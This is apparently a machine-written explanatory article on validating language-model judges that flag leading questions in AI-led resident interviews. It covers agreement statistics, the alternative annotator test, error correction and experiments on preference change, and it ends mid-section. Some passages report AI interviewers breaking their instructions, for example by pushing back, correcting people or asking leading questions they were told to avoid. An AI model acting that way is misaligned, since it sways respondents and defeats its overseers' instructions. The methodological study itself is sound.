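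A keyword list can work in this setting because the dangerous assumptions are nearly always about abuse. In an interview about preferences, almost any word could introduce an idea that the respondent didn't have. The city could add "shade" to its list, but then the program would also flag questions to residents who had brought up shade themselves. In Haginoya and colleagues' study, the program agreed with human coders 72 percent of the time (kappa = 0.49) on the simpler choice between recommended and not recommended questions. They don't report how accurate it was for the two suggestive types.

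Szojka and colleagues describe two other systems from 2023 that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, also trained on labeled questions. One agreed with human coders on 87 percent of questions when separating open from closed ones, but it found only 65 percent of the closed ones. About 83 percent of its training questions were open. The other reached a kappa of 0.80 for invitations, wh- questions and option-posing questions. Neither result covers suggestive questions as a separate type.

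### When the label depends on an earlier turn

A general-purpose model can often recognize a question's form without special training. For *What do you say?* (Ocumpaugh, Wei and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed children who were playing an astronomy game at a summer camp. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the definition of each code and a few examples, and compared its labels with a person's. They required a kappa above 0.7 before using the model to do the coding.

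| Code for the interviewer's question | Kappa, two people | Kappa, GPT-4o and a person | Share of GPT-4o's labels that the person shared | Share of the person's labels that GPT-4o found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 0.89 | 0.82 | 100% | 73% |
| Closed | 0.81 | 0.75 | 83% | 71% |
| Follow-up | 0.78 | 0.57 | 45% | 100% |
| Process | 0.78 | 0.50 | 44% | 78% |
| Reframing | 0.75 | 0.47 | 38% | 75% |

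GPT-4o met the requirement only for open-ended and closed questions, so a person coded the other three types. Two of those are follow-ups, which ask the child to expand on an earlier answer, and reframings, which restate part of one. The human coder disagreed with more than half of the follow-up and reframing labels that GPT-4o assigned.

The third failure has a different explanation. A process question asks how the child is thinking or deciding, and a coder can usually recognize one from the question itself. But the two human coders also agreed poorly on this code before they discussed their differences, with a kappa of 0.25. GPT-4o received only a written definition and some examples, so if the coders settled hard cases in ways that never reached the codebook, the model did not have that information.

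The result for reframing matters most for leading questions. When the city's interviewer turns "somewhere to sit" into "a quiet green space", a judge has to recognize that the question restates an answer, find that answer, and compare the two. GPT-4o often failed to recognize the restatement. A newer judge may well do better, since GPT-4o is an older model and the sample of interviews was small, but good results on open and closed questions don't show that it will.

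The evidence is mixed on whether showing the model more of the conversation improves its agreement with human raters. In *Evaluating the performance of large language models in taxonomic classification of questions*, Sakib, Hurst and Safayeni (2026) describe their earlier test of GPT-4 on questions from meetings about design projects. Adding the remarks before and after each question lowered the model's agreement with human coders. This surprised them, because people who code such meetings often go back to the recording for context. The finding is tentative because the test set had only 30 questions, but it suggests that a team should compare several amounts of context instead of assuming that the longest excerpt is best.

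In their newer study, Sakib and colleagues used a much larger set of 1,942 questions from 31 meetings between student teams and their tutor. They asked GPT-4.1 to label questions as low-level (asking for information), deep-reasoning (asking for causes or explanations) or generative (inviting new possibilities). The model agreed with the human labels on about 80 percent of the questions, compared with about 86 percent agreement between two people. Two-thirds of the questions were low-level, so always choosing that label would have given 67 percent agreement. Kappa between the model and the human labels, estimated from the published error rates, is about 0.57.

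GPT-4.1 classified 93 percent of the low-level questions correctly but only 53 percent of the generative ones. Designers often phrase a proposal as a yes/no question, and the model mistook nearly half of these for requests to confirm or judge something. The same ambiguity occurs in interviews, where "Could the bench go by the north wall?" may be a question about space or a suggestion that the bench belongs there. A judge that can't distinguish the two will miss suggestions that an interviewer phrases politely.

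Agreement was also much lower when the scheme's three categories were divided into 21 subcategories. GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on 52.5 percent of questions, while two people had agreed on 74.7 percent. A judge that does well at labeling questions as leading or not may likewise agree less with human raters if a codebook also requires it to label why or how strongly a question leads.

Most of these results therefore come from questions that a model labeled with little or none of the surrounding conversation:

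| Study | What the model labeled | Earlier conversation available to the model | Codes related to leading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivey and colleagues | An interviewer's utterances | The rest of the excerpt | Leading questions |
| Roberts and colleagues | Draft survey questions | None, since nobody had asked them yet | Two similar codes |
| Szojka and colleagues | Utterances from forensic interviews and trials | None reported | None |
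| Ocumpaugh and colleagues | Utterances from classroom interviews | Not reported | Reframing, in part |
| Sakib and colleagues | Questions from design meetings | Other questions, but not the talk between them | Proposals, in part |
| Haginoya and colleagues | Questions to a virtual child | The previous question, to detect repetition | Two suggestive types |

Only Ivey and colleagues tested a judge that had to find leading questions within a conversation. Their alpha of 0.70 is much lower than the kappa of 0.93 for forensic question types, but the tasks are too different for the gap to show which kind of model is better.

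### How much the prompt matters

Sakib and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same questions with seven different prompts. When the prompt named the scheme but didn't define the categories, the model matched 57 percent of the human labels, which is worse than always answering "low-level". Adding definitions raised agreement to 70 percent. The best prompts reached about 80 percent. In addition to the definitions, they contained an example of each subcategory and either gave the model 90 questions labeled by subcategory or asked it to assign subcategories.

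This suggests that a judge benefits from the same detailed instructions as a human rater. Ivey and colleagues defined a leading question without giving examples, so a fuller codebook might raise agreement both among the raters and between the raters and the judge.

Examples from one set of transcripts may also help a judge rate another. Sakib and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two collections of design questions, giving them examples from either the same collection or the other one. Agreement was between 77 and 85 percent. Switching to the other collection's examples significantly lowered agreement only for GPT-4.1 on one collection. Both collections came from engineering courses, so this is weak evidence that examples from a forensic interview would help a judge rate an interview about an empty lot.

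The format of the task can cause errors unrelated to how well the model understands the questions. When Sakib and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 long lists of questions, it sometimes skipped one or returned the labels in the wrong order, so they limited each list to 50. Ivey and colleagues' judge also returns its flags as a list, with one entry per utterance. If it left out an entry, every later flag would be matched to the wrong utterance. A program can catch this by checking that each flag carries the number of its utterance.

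### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

None of these studies tested a trained classifier and a prompted judge on the same leading questions, so the choice between them depends mostly on what each one needs. A classifier needs labeled questions to train on, and Szojka and colleagues' training data contained about 19,000 invitations. If 5 percent of questions are leading, raters would have to label about 380,000 questions to find that many leading ones. Szojka and colleagues think newer models could work with less data, but finding even 1,000 leading questions would require about 20,000 labels.

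Those labels would also have to be reliable. A classifier trained on one rater's flags will reproduce that rater's threshold, and one trained on a mix of strict and lenient raters will learn a threshold somewhere between theirs. If the city later decides that open questions containing an assumption count as leading, it must have raters relabel the data and then retrain the classifier. With a prompted judge, it can change one sentence of the codebook and rerun the transcripts the same afternoon.

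On the other hand, a classifier doesn't change unless someone retrains it, and a model as small as RoBERTa can run on an ordinary computer, so residents' transcripts would never have to leave the city's offices. Most prompted judges run on a company's servers, and the company may alter or withdraw the model during a study. Prompted judges can also give different labels to the same question. In Sakib and colleagues' earlier test, about 3 percent of GPT-4's labels changed when the researchers repeated a run with the same prompt.

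Both approaches are much faster than people. Szojka and colleagues' model codes an interview in less than a minute, while a person takes between half an hour and several hours. In Roberts and colleagues' study, the experts needed about 15 minutes per survey question and the language model needed less than one minute.

A team could combine the two by using a classifier to pick out yes/no questions, which are the most likely to be leading, and sending only those to a judge, together with the earlier turns. This would save money on tens of thousands of interviews. But a leading open question, such as "What do you value most about having a park there?", would not reach the judge, because the classifier would filter it out with the other open questions.

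## Checking a judge and correcting its errors

A team that wants to replace human raters with a language-model judge has to decide how much agreement is enough. The team can compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between two people, but similar values can be misleading.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used a judge to label how 14 models reply when a user disputes their answer. On whether the model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that the distinction is hard. But the judge matched only 44.9 percent of the labels on which both people agreed, so the difficulty of the distinction doesn't explain all of the judge's errors.

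### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each rater in turn. Their test needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 labeled items. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 100 questions from the Mill Street interviews, and the judge labels the same ones. The test then works as follows:

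1. Leave Ana out. For each question, count how many of the other raters gave the same label as Ana, and how many gave the same label as the judge.
2. Calculate the share of questions on which the judge did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both shares.
3. Subtract a margin from Ana's share, because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
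4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Ana's reduced share. If it is, the judge wins against Ana.
5. Do the same for Ben and Carla, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

For example, suppose Ana and the judge tie on 90 questions, Ana does better on six and the judge on four. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.94 and Ana's is 0.96. Subtracting a margin of 0.1 lowers Ana's share to 0.86, so the judge wins. A judge can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than every rater.

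Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed. But the results depended on the task. When models rated photographs of skin lesions, for example, they passed on color but struggled with shape. A judge of leading questions therefore needs to be tested on that task.

### A judge that never flags anything

The basic test doesn't work well for rare labels. A judge that never flags anything can do worse than Ana only on the questions she flags. If she flags 5 percent of questions, the gap between their shares can't exceed 0.05, which is smaller than any of the suggested margins, so the judge would probably pass despite being useless.

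To address this problem, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to questions with the rarer label, so that leading and non-leading questions count equally overall. A judge that never flags a question as leading would then fail. But the result would depend mostly on a handful of leading questions. If 5 of 100 questions are leading, the weighted test is about as informative as an unweighted test with 19 questions, according to their formula for effective sample size. To match an unweighted test with 100 questions, the team would need about 530.

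*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the test that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10 percent.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The dataset mattered most. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasion, where replacing one human label lowered alpha from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18. Rating leading questions also requires judging how words may influence someone, so the persuasion result is a reason for caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge Ivey and colleagues used,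 passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, more than any other model, but not on persuasion.

One dataset, of small photographs, came with correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, but none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

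### When all the raters miss the same thing

Both tests use the raters' shared opinion as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels like "leading" and "not leading", the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label. Suppose every rater accepts "so green space matters a lot to you" as a fair summary of "maybe some trees". A judge that also accepts it gets full credit, while a judge that correctly flags it scores lower than the raters. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the judge and the raters share.

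Recruiting more raters helps only if they notice different things. In data on the safety of chatbot replies, Omar and colleagues found that four models passed the test with all the raters pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The city could run the test once with raters who live near Mill Street and once with raters from elsewhere.

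The team can also plant leading questions in the transcripts. It might take 100 neutral questions, rewrite half to favor the park or the garage, and check whether the raters and the judge rate the rewritten ones as leading. This can reveal kinds of leading questions that both the raters and the judge miss, but only kinds that the team has thought of.

### Instructions change the threshold

Small changes to the prompt can move a judge's threshold for flagging a question.

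Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, had AI agents act as customers of banks and fashion shops and recommend improvements to the websites. Three people and a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, decided whether the recommendations were useful. At first the judge accepted too many, including 43 percent of those the people had rejected. The team then added one sentence that encouraged conservative judgments, and kappa between the judge and the majority of the raters rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

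This is weak evidence for the particular sentence, because people rated only 43 recommendations. If about half were useful, a rise of 0.08 means the judge agreed with the raters on about two more recommendations. The team also seems to have measured the improvement on the same recommendations that revealed the problem, so the sentence may help less with new ones.

The raters' agreement is also an imperfect benchmark for the judge. Chowdhury and colleagues compare the judge's 0.48 with a kappa of 0.72 among the raters, but the raters reached that figure only after a debate, up from 0.38. The judge took no part in the debate, so 0.72 isn't a fair measure of how well an independent person would have done.

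A false positive rate of 0.43 would be far too high for detecting leading questions. If 50 of 1,000 questions are leading, the judge would wrongly flag about 410 of the other 950. But not every judge should be told to be conservative, because a conservative judge also misses more leading questions. GPT-4 missed every survey question that an expert thought implied an acceptable answer, so it needed the opposite instruction. A team has to measure false flags and missed questions separately before it changes the prompt.

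Examples in the prompt can also shift the judge's threshold. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts gave 89 percent of summaries the top score for factual consistency, while most models gave it to only about 30 percent. Adding four rated examples to the prompt brought the models' scores closer to the experts'. Examples could also shift the threshold for leading questions. If half of the examples are leading, the judge might start to flag too many questions.

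### Different runs, models and families

In Sakib and colleagues' test of GPT-4, about 3 percent of labels changed between runs. At that rate, a judge would change about 30 labels per 1,000 questions, which is a lot if only 50 of the questions are leading. Omar and colleagues used a single label from the judge for each item, so their pass rates don't account for this variation. Taking the majority label from several runs removes some of the random changes, but not the mistakes that the judge makes every time.

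Changing the prompt or the model can have a larger effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed Omar and colleagues' test on 12 datasets with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and on 16 with a prompt that contained examples. When Chowdhury and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with the newer GPT-5.5, kappa with the raters rose from 0.48 to 0.59. A newer model may therefore be a better judge, but error rates measured with the old model no longer apply.

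Researchers also worry that a judge may favor text from its own model family. Because one of Anthropic's Claude models had written the recommendations, Chowdhury and colleagues chose an OpenAI judge. This choice reduces the risk but can't show how large the bias would have been. Alnasser and colleagues had their main judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, label its own replies too, and used an OpenAI model as a second judge to check the results.

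Other problems are easily mistaken for family bias. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong, and measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A judge that guesses at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A judge from Google's Gemma family scored 0.18 on answers from another Gemma model and 0.53 on answers from Alibaba's Qwen. The Gemma model's answers were probably just harder to mark, because Mistral Large, which belongs to neither family, also scored lower on them (0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's).

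Ivey and colleagues' results can't show whether judges favor their own model family when rating leading questions, because all the interviewers ran on one model, from a different family than the judge. A better test would use two interviewers from different families, a judge from each family, and human labels for both sets of questions. If each judge missed more leading questions from its own family's interviewer than the other judge did, family bias would be a likely explanation.

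### A judge that ranks two interviewers wrongly

Suppose the city compares two interviewers that have each asked 10,000 questions, 5 percent of them leading. The judge's specificity is 0.97 for both, so it wrongly flags 3 percent of the questions that aren't leading. Its sensitivity is 0.70 for the first interviewer, whose leading questions are mostly obvious tag questions, but only 0.40 for the second, whose leading questions tend to be paraphrases that add its own ideas.

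| | First interviewer | Second interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Leading questions | 500 | 500 |
| Leading questions that the judge flags | 350 | 200 |
| Other questions that the judge flags | 285 | 285 |
| All flags | 635 (6.35%) | 485 (4.85%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 41% |

The second interviewer leads respondents as often as the first, but its leading questions are harder to notice. The city might choose it because it looks less leading.

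A team that knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the flag rate. The judge flags some leading questions correctly and some other questions by mistake, so

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. For the first interviewer, it gives

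(0.0635 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0335 / 0.67 = 0.05

For the second, it gives 0.0185 / 0.37, which is also 0.05. The correction recovers the true rate but doesn't show which flags are wrong. If the city wants to set aside individual answers, a person still has to check each flag.

The correction works only if the team measures the judge's errors separately for each interviewer. If the team uses the first interviewer's sensitivity of 0.70 for both, the second interviewer's corrected rate is 0.0185 / 0.67, or about 2.8 percent. The correction then makes the comparison worse, because it widens the gap between the interviewers from 1.5 percentage points in the uncorrected flag rates to 2.2 in the corrected rates.

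Fiedler found the same problem in simulations. In his biology example, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confidence interval that wrongly favored the weaker model.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) recommend using judges more modestly, to screen out weak models rather than to replace human raters. They had five models interpret excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. A judge's scores followed the broad trends in human ratings of the models, but differed considerably in size. Their advice is sensible, but even screening can fail if the judge's sensitivity differs as much as in the Mill Street example.

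When leading questions are rare, small errors in the specificity estimate also change the corrected rate a lot. If the team estimates the first interviewer's specificity as 0.95 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate falls from 5 percent to about 2.1 percent. A much larger error in sensitivity, estimating it as 0.80 instead of 0.70, lowers the corrected rate only to 4.4 percent.

### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

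To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the questions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty from this human-labeled sample. Suppose raters label 1,000 random questions from the first interviewer, and the judge labels so many that its flag rate is practically exact. The corrected rate then has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone have a margin of about 1.4 points, so the team would get a more precise estimate without the judge.

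The formula does worse because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. It ignores how many leading questions the raters found. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. It starts with the raters' estimate and adjusts it with the judge's labels:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *w* × (judge's flag rate overall − judge's flag rate in the sample)

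Suppose the raters find that 5.4 percent of the 1,000 questions are leading, and the judge flags 7.0 percent of the same questions. Across all of the first interviewer's questions, the judge flags 6.35 percent. The sample therefore probably contains slightly too many leading questions by chance, and the team should lower its estimate. The original method sets *w* to 1, which subtracts the full difference between the judge's two rates and gives 5.4 − 0.65, or 4.75 percent.

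This adjustment is too large, because many flags are wrong and some of the extra flags in the sample may be false alarms. A refinement called PPI++ chooses *w* to make the estimate as precise as possible. The best value here is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 5.05 percent.

The table shows approximate 95 percent margins for each method with 1,000 human labels per interviewer. They are calculated as if the questions were independent, so the real margins would be wider.

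| Method | First interviewer (sensitivity 0.70) | Second interviewer (sensitivity 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.4 points | ±1.4 points |
| Correction formula | ±1.8 points | ±3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, *w* = 1 | ±1.3 points | ±1.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.1 points | ±1.3 points |

For the first interviewer, PPI++ makes 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,560. For the second, it makes them only as informative as about 1,160, because the judge's flags predict the raters' labels poorly. With *w* set to 1, the second interviewer's estimate is less precise than one based on the human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference also adds little precision when raters have already labeled most of the transcripts, because few unlabeled questions remain for the judge to add information about.

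The human-labeled sample must come from the same kind of interviews as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when it doesn't, for example if raters label last year's interviews and the judge labels this year's. The correction formula still works in that case if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But a new system prompt may change them, so it is safer to have raters label a random sample of this year's interviews. Neither method can correct mistakes in the human labels, because both treat those labels as the truth.

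### A validation procedure

A team that wants to report how often its interviewers ask leading questions could proceed as follows:

1. **Tune the judge on separate practice transcripts.** Adjust the codebook, the examples and the threshold, then fix the prompt and the model version.
2. **Draw a random sample for each interviewer.** If 5 percent of questions are leading, 1,000 questions will contain about 50 leading ones. An estimated sensitivity of 0.70 would then have a confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.83. This is precise enough to notice a drop to 0.40 for another interviewer, but not a drop to 0.60.
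3. **Include questions that the judge didn't flag.** It is tempting to have people check only the flags, but then nobody finds the questions that the judge missed. For the first interviewer, only about one in 62 unflagged questions is leading, so this takes a lot of reading.
4. **Have at least three raters label the sample separately.** They should use the judge's codebook, see the same amount of conversation and not know what the judge flagged. If this is too expensive, Alnasser and colleagues offer a cheaper model: one expert labeled 320 replies, and another labeled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. With only two raters, however, there is no majority to compare the judge with.
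5. **Run the weighted alternative annotator test.** Report the raters' own agreement next to the result. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on their version of the test if the raters' alpha is below 0.2, because a judge that labels at random can pass when people barely agree.
6. **Repeat the judging.** Run the judge several times on the sample and report how many flags change. Then try a judge from another model family, and compare both judges with the raters.
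7. **Report sensitivity and specificity for each interviewer, with confidence intervals.** If they differ clearly, don't combine them. If they look similar, keep in mind that a small sample can hide a difference.
8. **Estimate each interviewer's rate of leading questions with PPI++.** Publish the uncorrected flag rate and the estimate from human labels alone as well, so that readers can see how much the judge changed the result.
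9. **Check again after any change.** A new judge, codebook, interviewer or language can alter the error rates, so the team needs new human labels before it reuses the correction.

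## How to test whether flagged questions change preferences

A corrected count of leading questions shows only how many the interviewer asked. The city needs a different kind of study to find out whether those questions changed what residents want.

### Measuring the change

The city could ask every resident, before and after the interview, how much they would like the lot on Mill Street to become a park, on a scale from 0 to 100. A resident's change is her second rating minus her first. Imagine that the average rises from 50 to 56 among residents who heard leading questions in favor of the park, and from 50 to 52 among residents who had the same interview with neutral questions. The effect of the leading questions is then

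(56 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 6 − 2 = 4 points

The neutral group's 2 points could come from anything the two interviews share, such as ten minutes spent thinking about the neighborhood.

The calculation also has to measure both groups' changes in the direction the leading questions favor. Suppose a third group hears questions that favor the garage, and its average park rating falls from 50 to 47. That group has moved 3 points toward the garage. The neutral group moved 2 points toward the park, which is −2 points toward the garage, so the effect is 3 − (−2), or 5 points. A team that forgot to reverse the neutral group's sign would get 3 − 2, or 1 point.

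If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the city needs about 390 residents in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point effect.

The choice of comparison group determines which effect a study measures. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured support for policies before and after conversations with language models, and its comparison group chatted with a model about travel. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in Britain. Most had a spoken conversation about feminism with GPT-4o, while the comparison group only recorded a short statement of their views. These comparisons can measure how a whole conversation changes opinions, but they can't isolate the effect of the leading questions in it.

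Frantzi and colleagues also included a condition in which the model had no assigned stance, and people's opinions still shifted in favor of feminism. A neutral interview could likewise shift residents' preferences. If the city's only comparison group were residents who had no interview, it would mistake that shift for an effect of the leading questions.

### Changes that can pass for a changed preference

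Some people give a different number the second time for no particular reason. These random changes mostly cancel out in a group's average, but they raise the share of people who changed their answer. A finding that 30% of residents changed their rating therefore means little unless the city knows how many change theirs without an interview. Answers in Frantzi and colleagues' comparison group were very stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between the first and second. But people can remember a number they gave a few minutes earlier, so answers a week apart would probably agree less.

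Regression to the mean is a more systematic problem. A very low first rating is often low partly by chance, so the second one tends to be closer to the average. If the average is 50, the two ratings correlate at 0.8 and their spread stays the same, residents who first gave the park a 20 will on average give it

50 + 0.8 × (20 − 50) = 26

The city's most skeptical residents appear to have moved 6 points toward the park, although nobody has tried to persuade them. A city that looked only at these residents could easily mistake the apparent shift for the effect of a leading question.

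Being interviewed also makes people think. Geiecke and Jaravel randomly assigned 466 Americans either to an AI-led interview about what gives their lives meaning or to open text boxes on the same subject. Afterward, 52 percent of the interviewed group said they could clearly pinpoint their sources of meaning, compared with 41 percent of the other group. The model had instructions not to lead, so its follow-ups most likely helped people sort out their thoughts. A resident who realizes during a neutral interview that she cares about shade may rate the park higher afterward, which is a real change that no leading question caused.

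If residents are randomly assigned to a leading or a neutral interview, random changes, regression to the mean and reflection affect both groups alike, so comparing the groups corrects for all three. The comparison doesn't correct for politeness. A resident who has just heard "A park would be lovely, wouldn't it?" knows which answer the interviewer seems to want and may raise her rating to be agreeable. Residents in the neutral group get no such hint, so politeness could account for some or all of the 4 points.

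### The Ohio State experiment

The most direct evidence on what an AI-led interview does to survey answers comes from a large experiment led from Ohio State University. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, a preliminary draft, randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to five versions of a survey in December 2024. The survey asked whether there should be a way for undocumented immigrants to stay in the country legally, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for it. Both questions had seven answer options. The versions differed in whether an AI interviewer took part, and when:

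- multiple-choice questions only
- each multiple-choice question, then the fixed question "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- each multiple-choice question, then an AI interview about the answer
- an AI interview on each issue, then the multiple-choice question
- AI interviews only

At the end of the survey, after some questions about politics and personality, everyone answered the two multiple-choice questions. For three of the groups, the team could therefore compare people's answers before and after, whether or not they had explained themselves in between. The table shows the results, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

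| | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average answer when the AI interview came first | 0.35 toward support (0.13 to 0.57) | No shift |
| Extra share who changed their answer after the fixed "why" question | 6 points (2 to 11) | 3 points (−1 to 7) |
| Extra share who changed their answer after an AI interview | 13 points (9 to 18) | 8 points (4 to 11) |

The extra shares are relative to people who answered only the multiple-choice questions. The shift of 0.35 is modest, about 0.18 standard deviations. It may not come from the interview alone, because the interviewed group's multiple-choice question began with a request to summarize their thoughts "now that you have discussed this and thought it through."

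People who changed their answers after an AI interview tended to move toward the ends of the scale. The average movement was tiny, at 0.064 for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs on a measure that runs from −3 to 3. For immigration, the fixed "why" question had nearly the same estimated effect (0.057), so the polarization may have little to do with AI. Before the study, Austin and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction, that people would become more consistent and less extreme after explaining their views.

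The experiment did not test leading questions. The system prompt instructed the interviewing model not to ask them, but also to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, which can introduce ideas into a conversation. A language model that checked the transcripts flagged about half of the interviews for breaking some instruction, nearly always by asking two questions at once. It flagged the interviewer for correcting people in about 6 percent of interviews and for pushing back in about 5 percent, and even these figures are probably too high. Austin and colleagues give no separate figure for leading questions, so the shift on immigration could come from reflection, a few leading questions, or both.

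A "neutral" interview can shift answers on one subject and not on another, so for Mill Street the city can't take the 2 points in its calculation from another study. It needs its own neutral group, and it should rate that group's transcripts too, because a model told not to lead may still ask leading questions.

### Asking again later

A second rating some time after the interview helps distinguish a changed preference from politeness toward the interviewer. The city could ask residents to rate the park again a week later, in an ordinary survey that doesn't mention the interview. Residents would have no interviewer to please, and fewer would remember their first rating.

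Some effects fade much sooner. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans gave advice on three real dilemmas in turn and filled in a questionnaire about their values each time. For the second dilemma, most of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers prompted the model to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The comparison group read a fixed text that the same three models had helped produce.

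Right after the conversations, people gave more weight to personal concerns, such as their own success, relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the comparison group, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. Both measurements were needed to show that the difference shrank. A study with only the first might have reported that chatbots change people's values.

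The dilemma had also changed, so the new subject may explain part of the fading. To interpret the result, Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's overall ranking of values, which changes slowly over years, from the values active while she makes a particular judgment. A short conversation can shift the active values without changing the ranking.

Which measurement matters more depends on how the city uses the interviews. Its summary relies on what residents said during the conversation, so even a shift that lasts ten minutes can bias it. If the city worries that the interviews changed residents' minds, only the later measurement is relevant. After a delay, however, some residents won't answer again, and if those who felt pushed are the least likely to return, the groups are no longer comparable. The city should therefore report how many people dropped out of each group.

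Asking residents whether they felt pushed is easier than measuring their preferences twice, but it may not show whether those preferences changed. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people's impressions of the model didn't predict how much their values shifted.

### If people construct preferences while answering

The phrase "changing a preference" implies that a resident had one before the interview, which many researchers doubt. Austin and colleagues discuss the political scientist John Zaller's theory that people answer opinion questions using whatever considerations come to mind most easily at that moment. For example, a resident might think of a bench after walking home with her tired mother, but want a garage after circling the block for parking.

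On this view, people have no stored number for a leading question to distort. A neutral interview also brings some considerations to mind, and a survey with no interview relies on those already in mind. Austin and colleagues conclude that researchers have "no clear answer about which constitutes a 'true' attitude," the quick answer or the one given after an interview.

The experiment works even if the true preference is unknown, because it compares two ways of asking. An effect of 4 points means that the wording changed the answers by that much. But the experiment can't show which group's answers are better. Calling the effect a "distortion" is a judgment about what should influence an answer, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

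The city still has good reason to trust the leading version less. If it gets an average of 56 with questions that favor the park and 47 with questions that favor the garage, whoever writes the questions can choose the result. Defenders of leading questions could answer that these questions sometimes remind people of something they care about but would have overlooked. The city could check this by giving both groups the same short list of arguments for each option before the later rating. If the gap closes, the leading questions probably drew attention to one side, and residents corrected for it once they saw both.

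### Why ordinary transcripts mislead

An experiment is needed because the interviewer adapts to the answers, so a resident who already leans toward the park may be asked more leading questions about it. The city already has thousands of transcripts with flags and could add ratings before and after each interview. But if residents who heard more leading questions changed more, their existing leanings might be the reason.

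Suppose 200 residents all start with a rating of 50. Half of them grow fonder of the park as they talk and end up 10 points higher, whatever the model asks. The model often responds to their enthusiasm with a question like "So a park would really make a difference to you, wouldn't it?" The other 100 don't change their ratings, and the model seldom asks them such a question.

| | Heard a leading question about the park | Did not |
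|---|---|---|
| Residents who moved up 10 points | 70 | 30 |
| Residents who didn't change | 20 | 80 |
| Average change | 7.8 points | 2.7 points |

Residents who heard a leading question moved about 5 points more than the others, even though the questions had no effect in this example. Adjusting for the first rating wouldn't help, because it was the same for everyone and the model was responding to something that happened during the interview. The city could adjust for what each resident said just before the question, but a transcript contains only the enthusiasm they expressed.

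The error can also make a question's effect look too small. A model that tends to challenge people's views may ask "Wouldn't you miss the parking?" only of the park's firmest supporters. Their preferences hardly change, so the question looks harmless, even if it would have swayed an undecided neighbor.

Raters also need to record which option each flagged question favors. If equal numbers of residents move 4 points toward the park and 4 points toward the garage, the changes cancel out, and a regression of raw change on the number of flags shows no effect.

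When Frantzi and colleagues coded their conversations, a language-model judge noted whether the AI asked questions that "presuppose a specific premise is true," and whether these amplified or weakened the user's opinion. Because the code is relative to the user's opinion, a question that amplifies pushes supporters and opponents of feminism in opposite directions. A study of preference change would need raters to combine the code with the opinion the user had expressed, or to record the favored answer directly. Frantzi and colleagues treat their coding as descriptive and don't use it to claim that such questions changed anyone's mind.

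### Randomizing the wording

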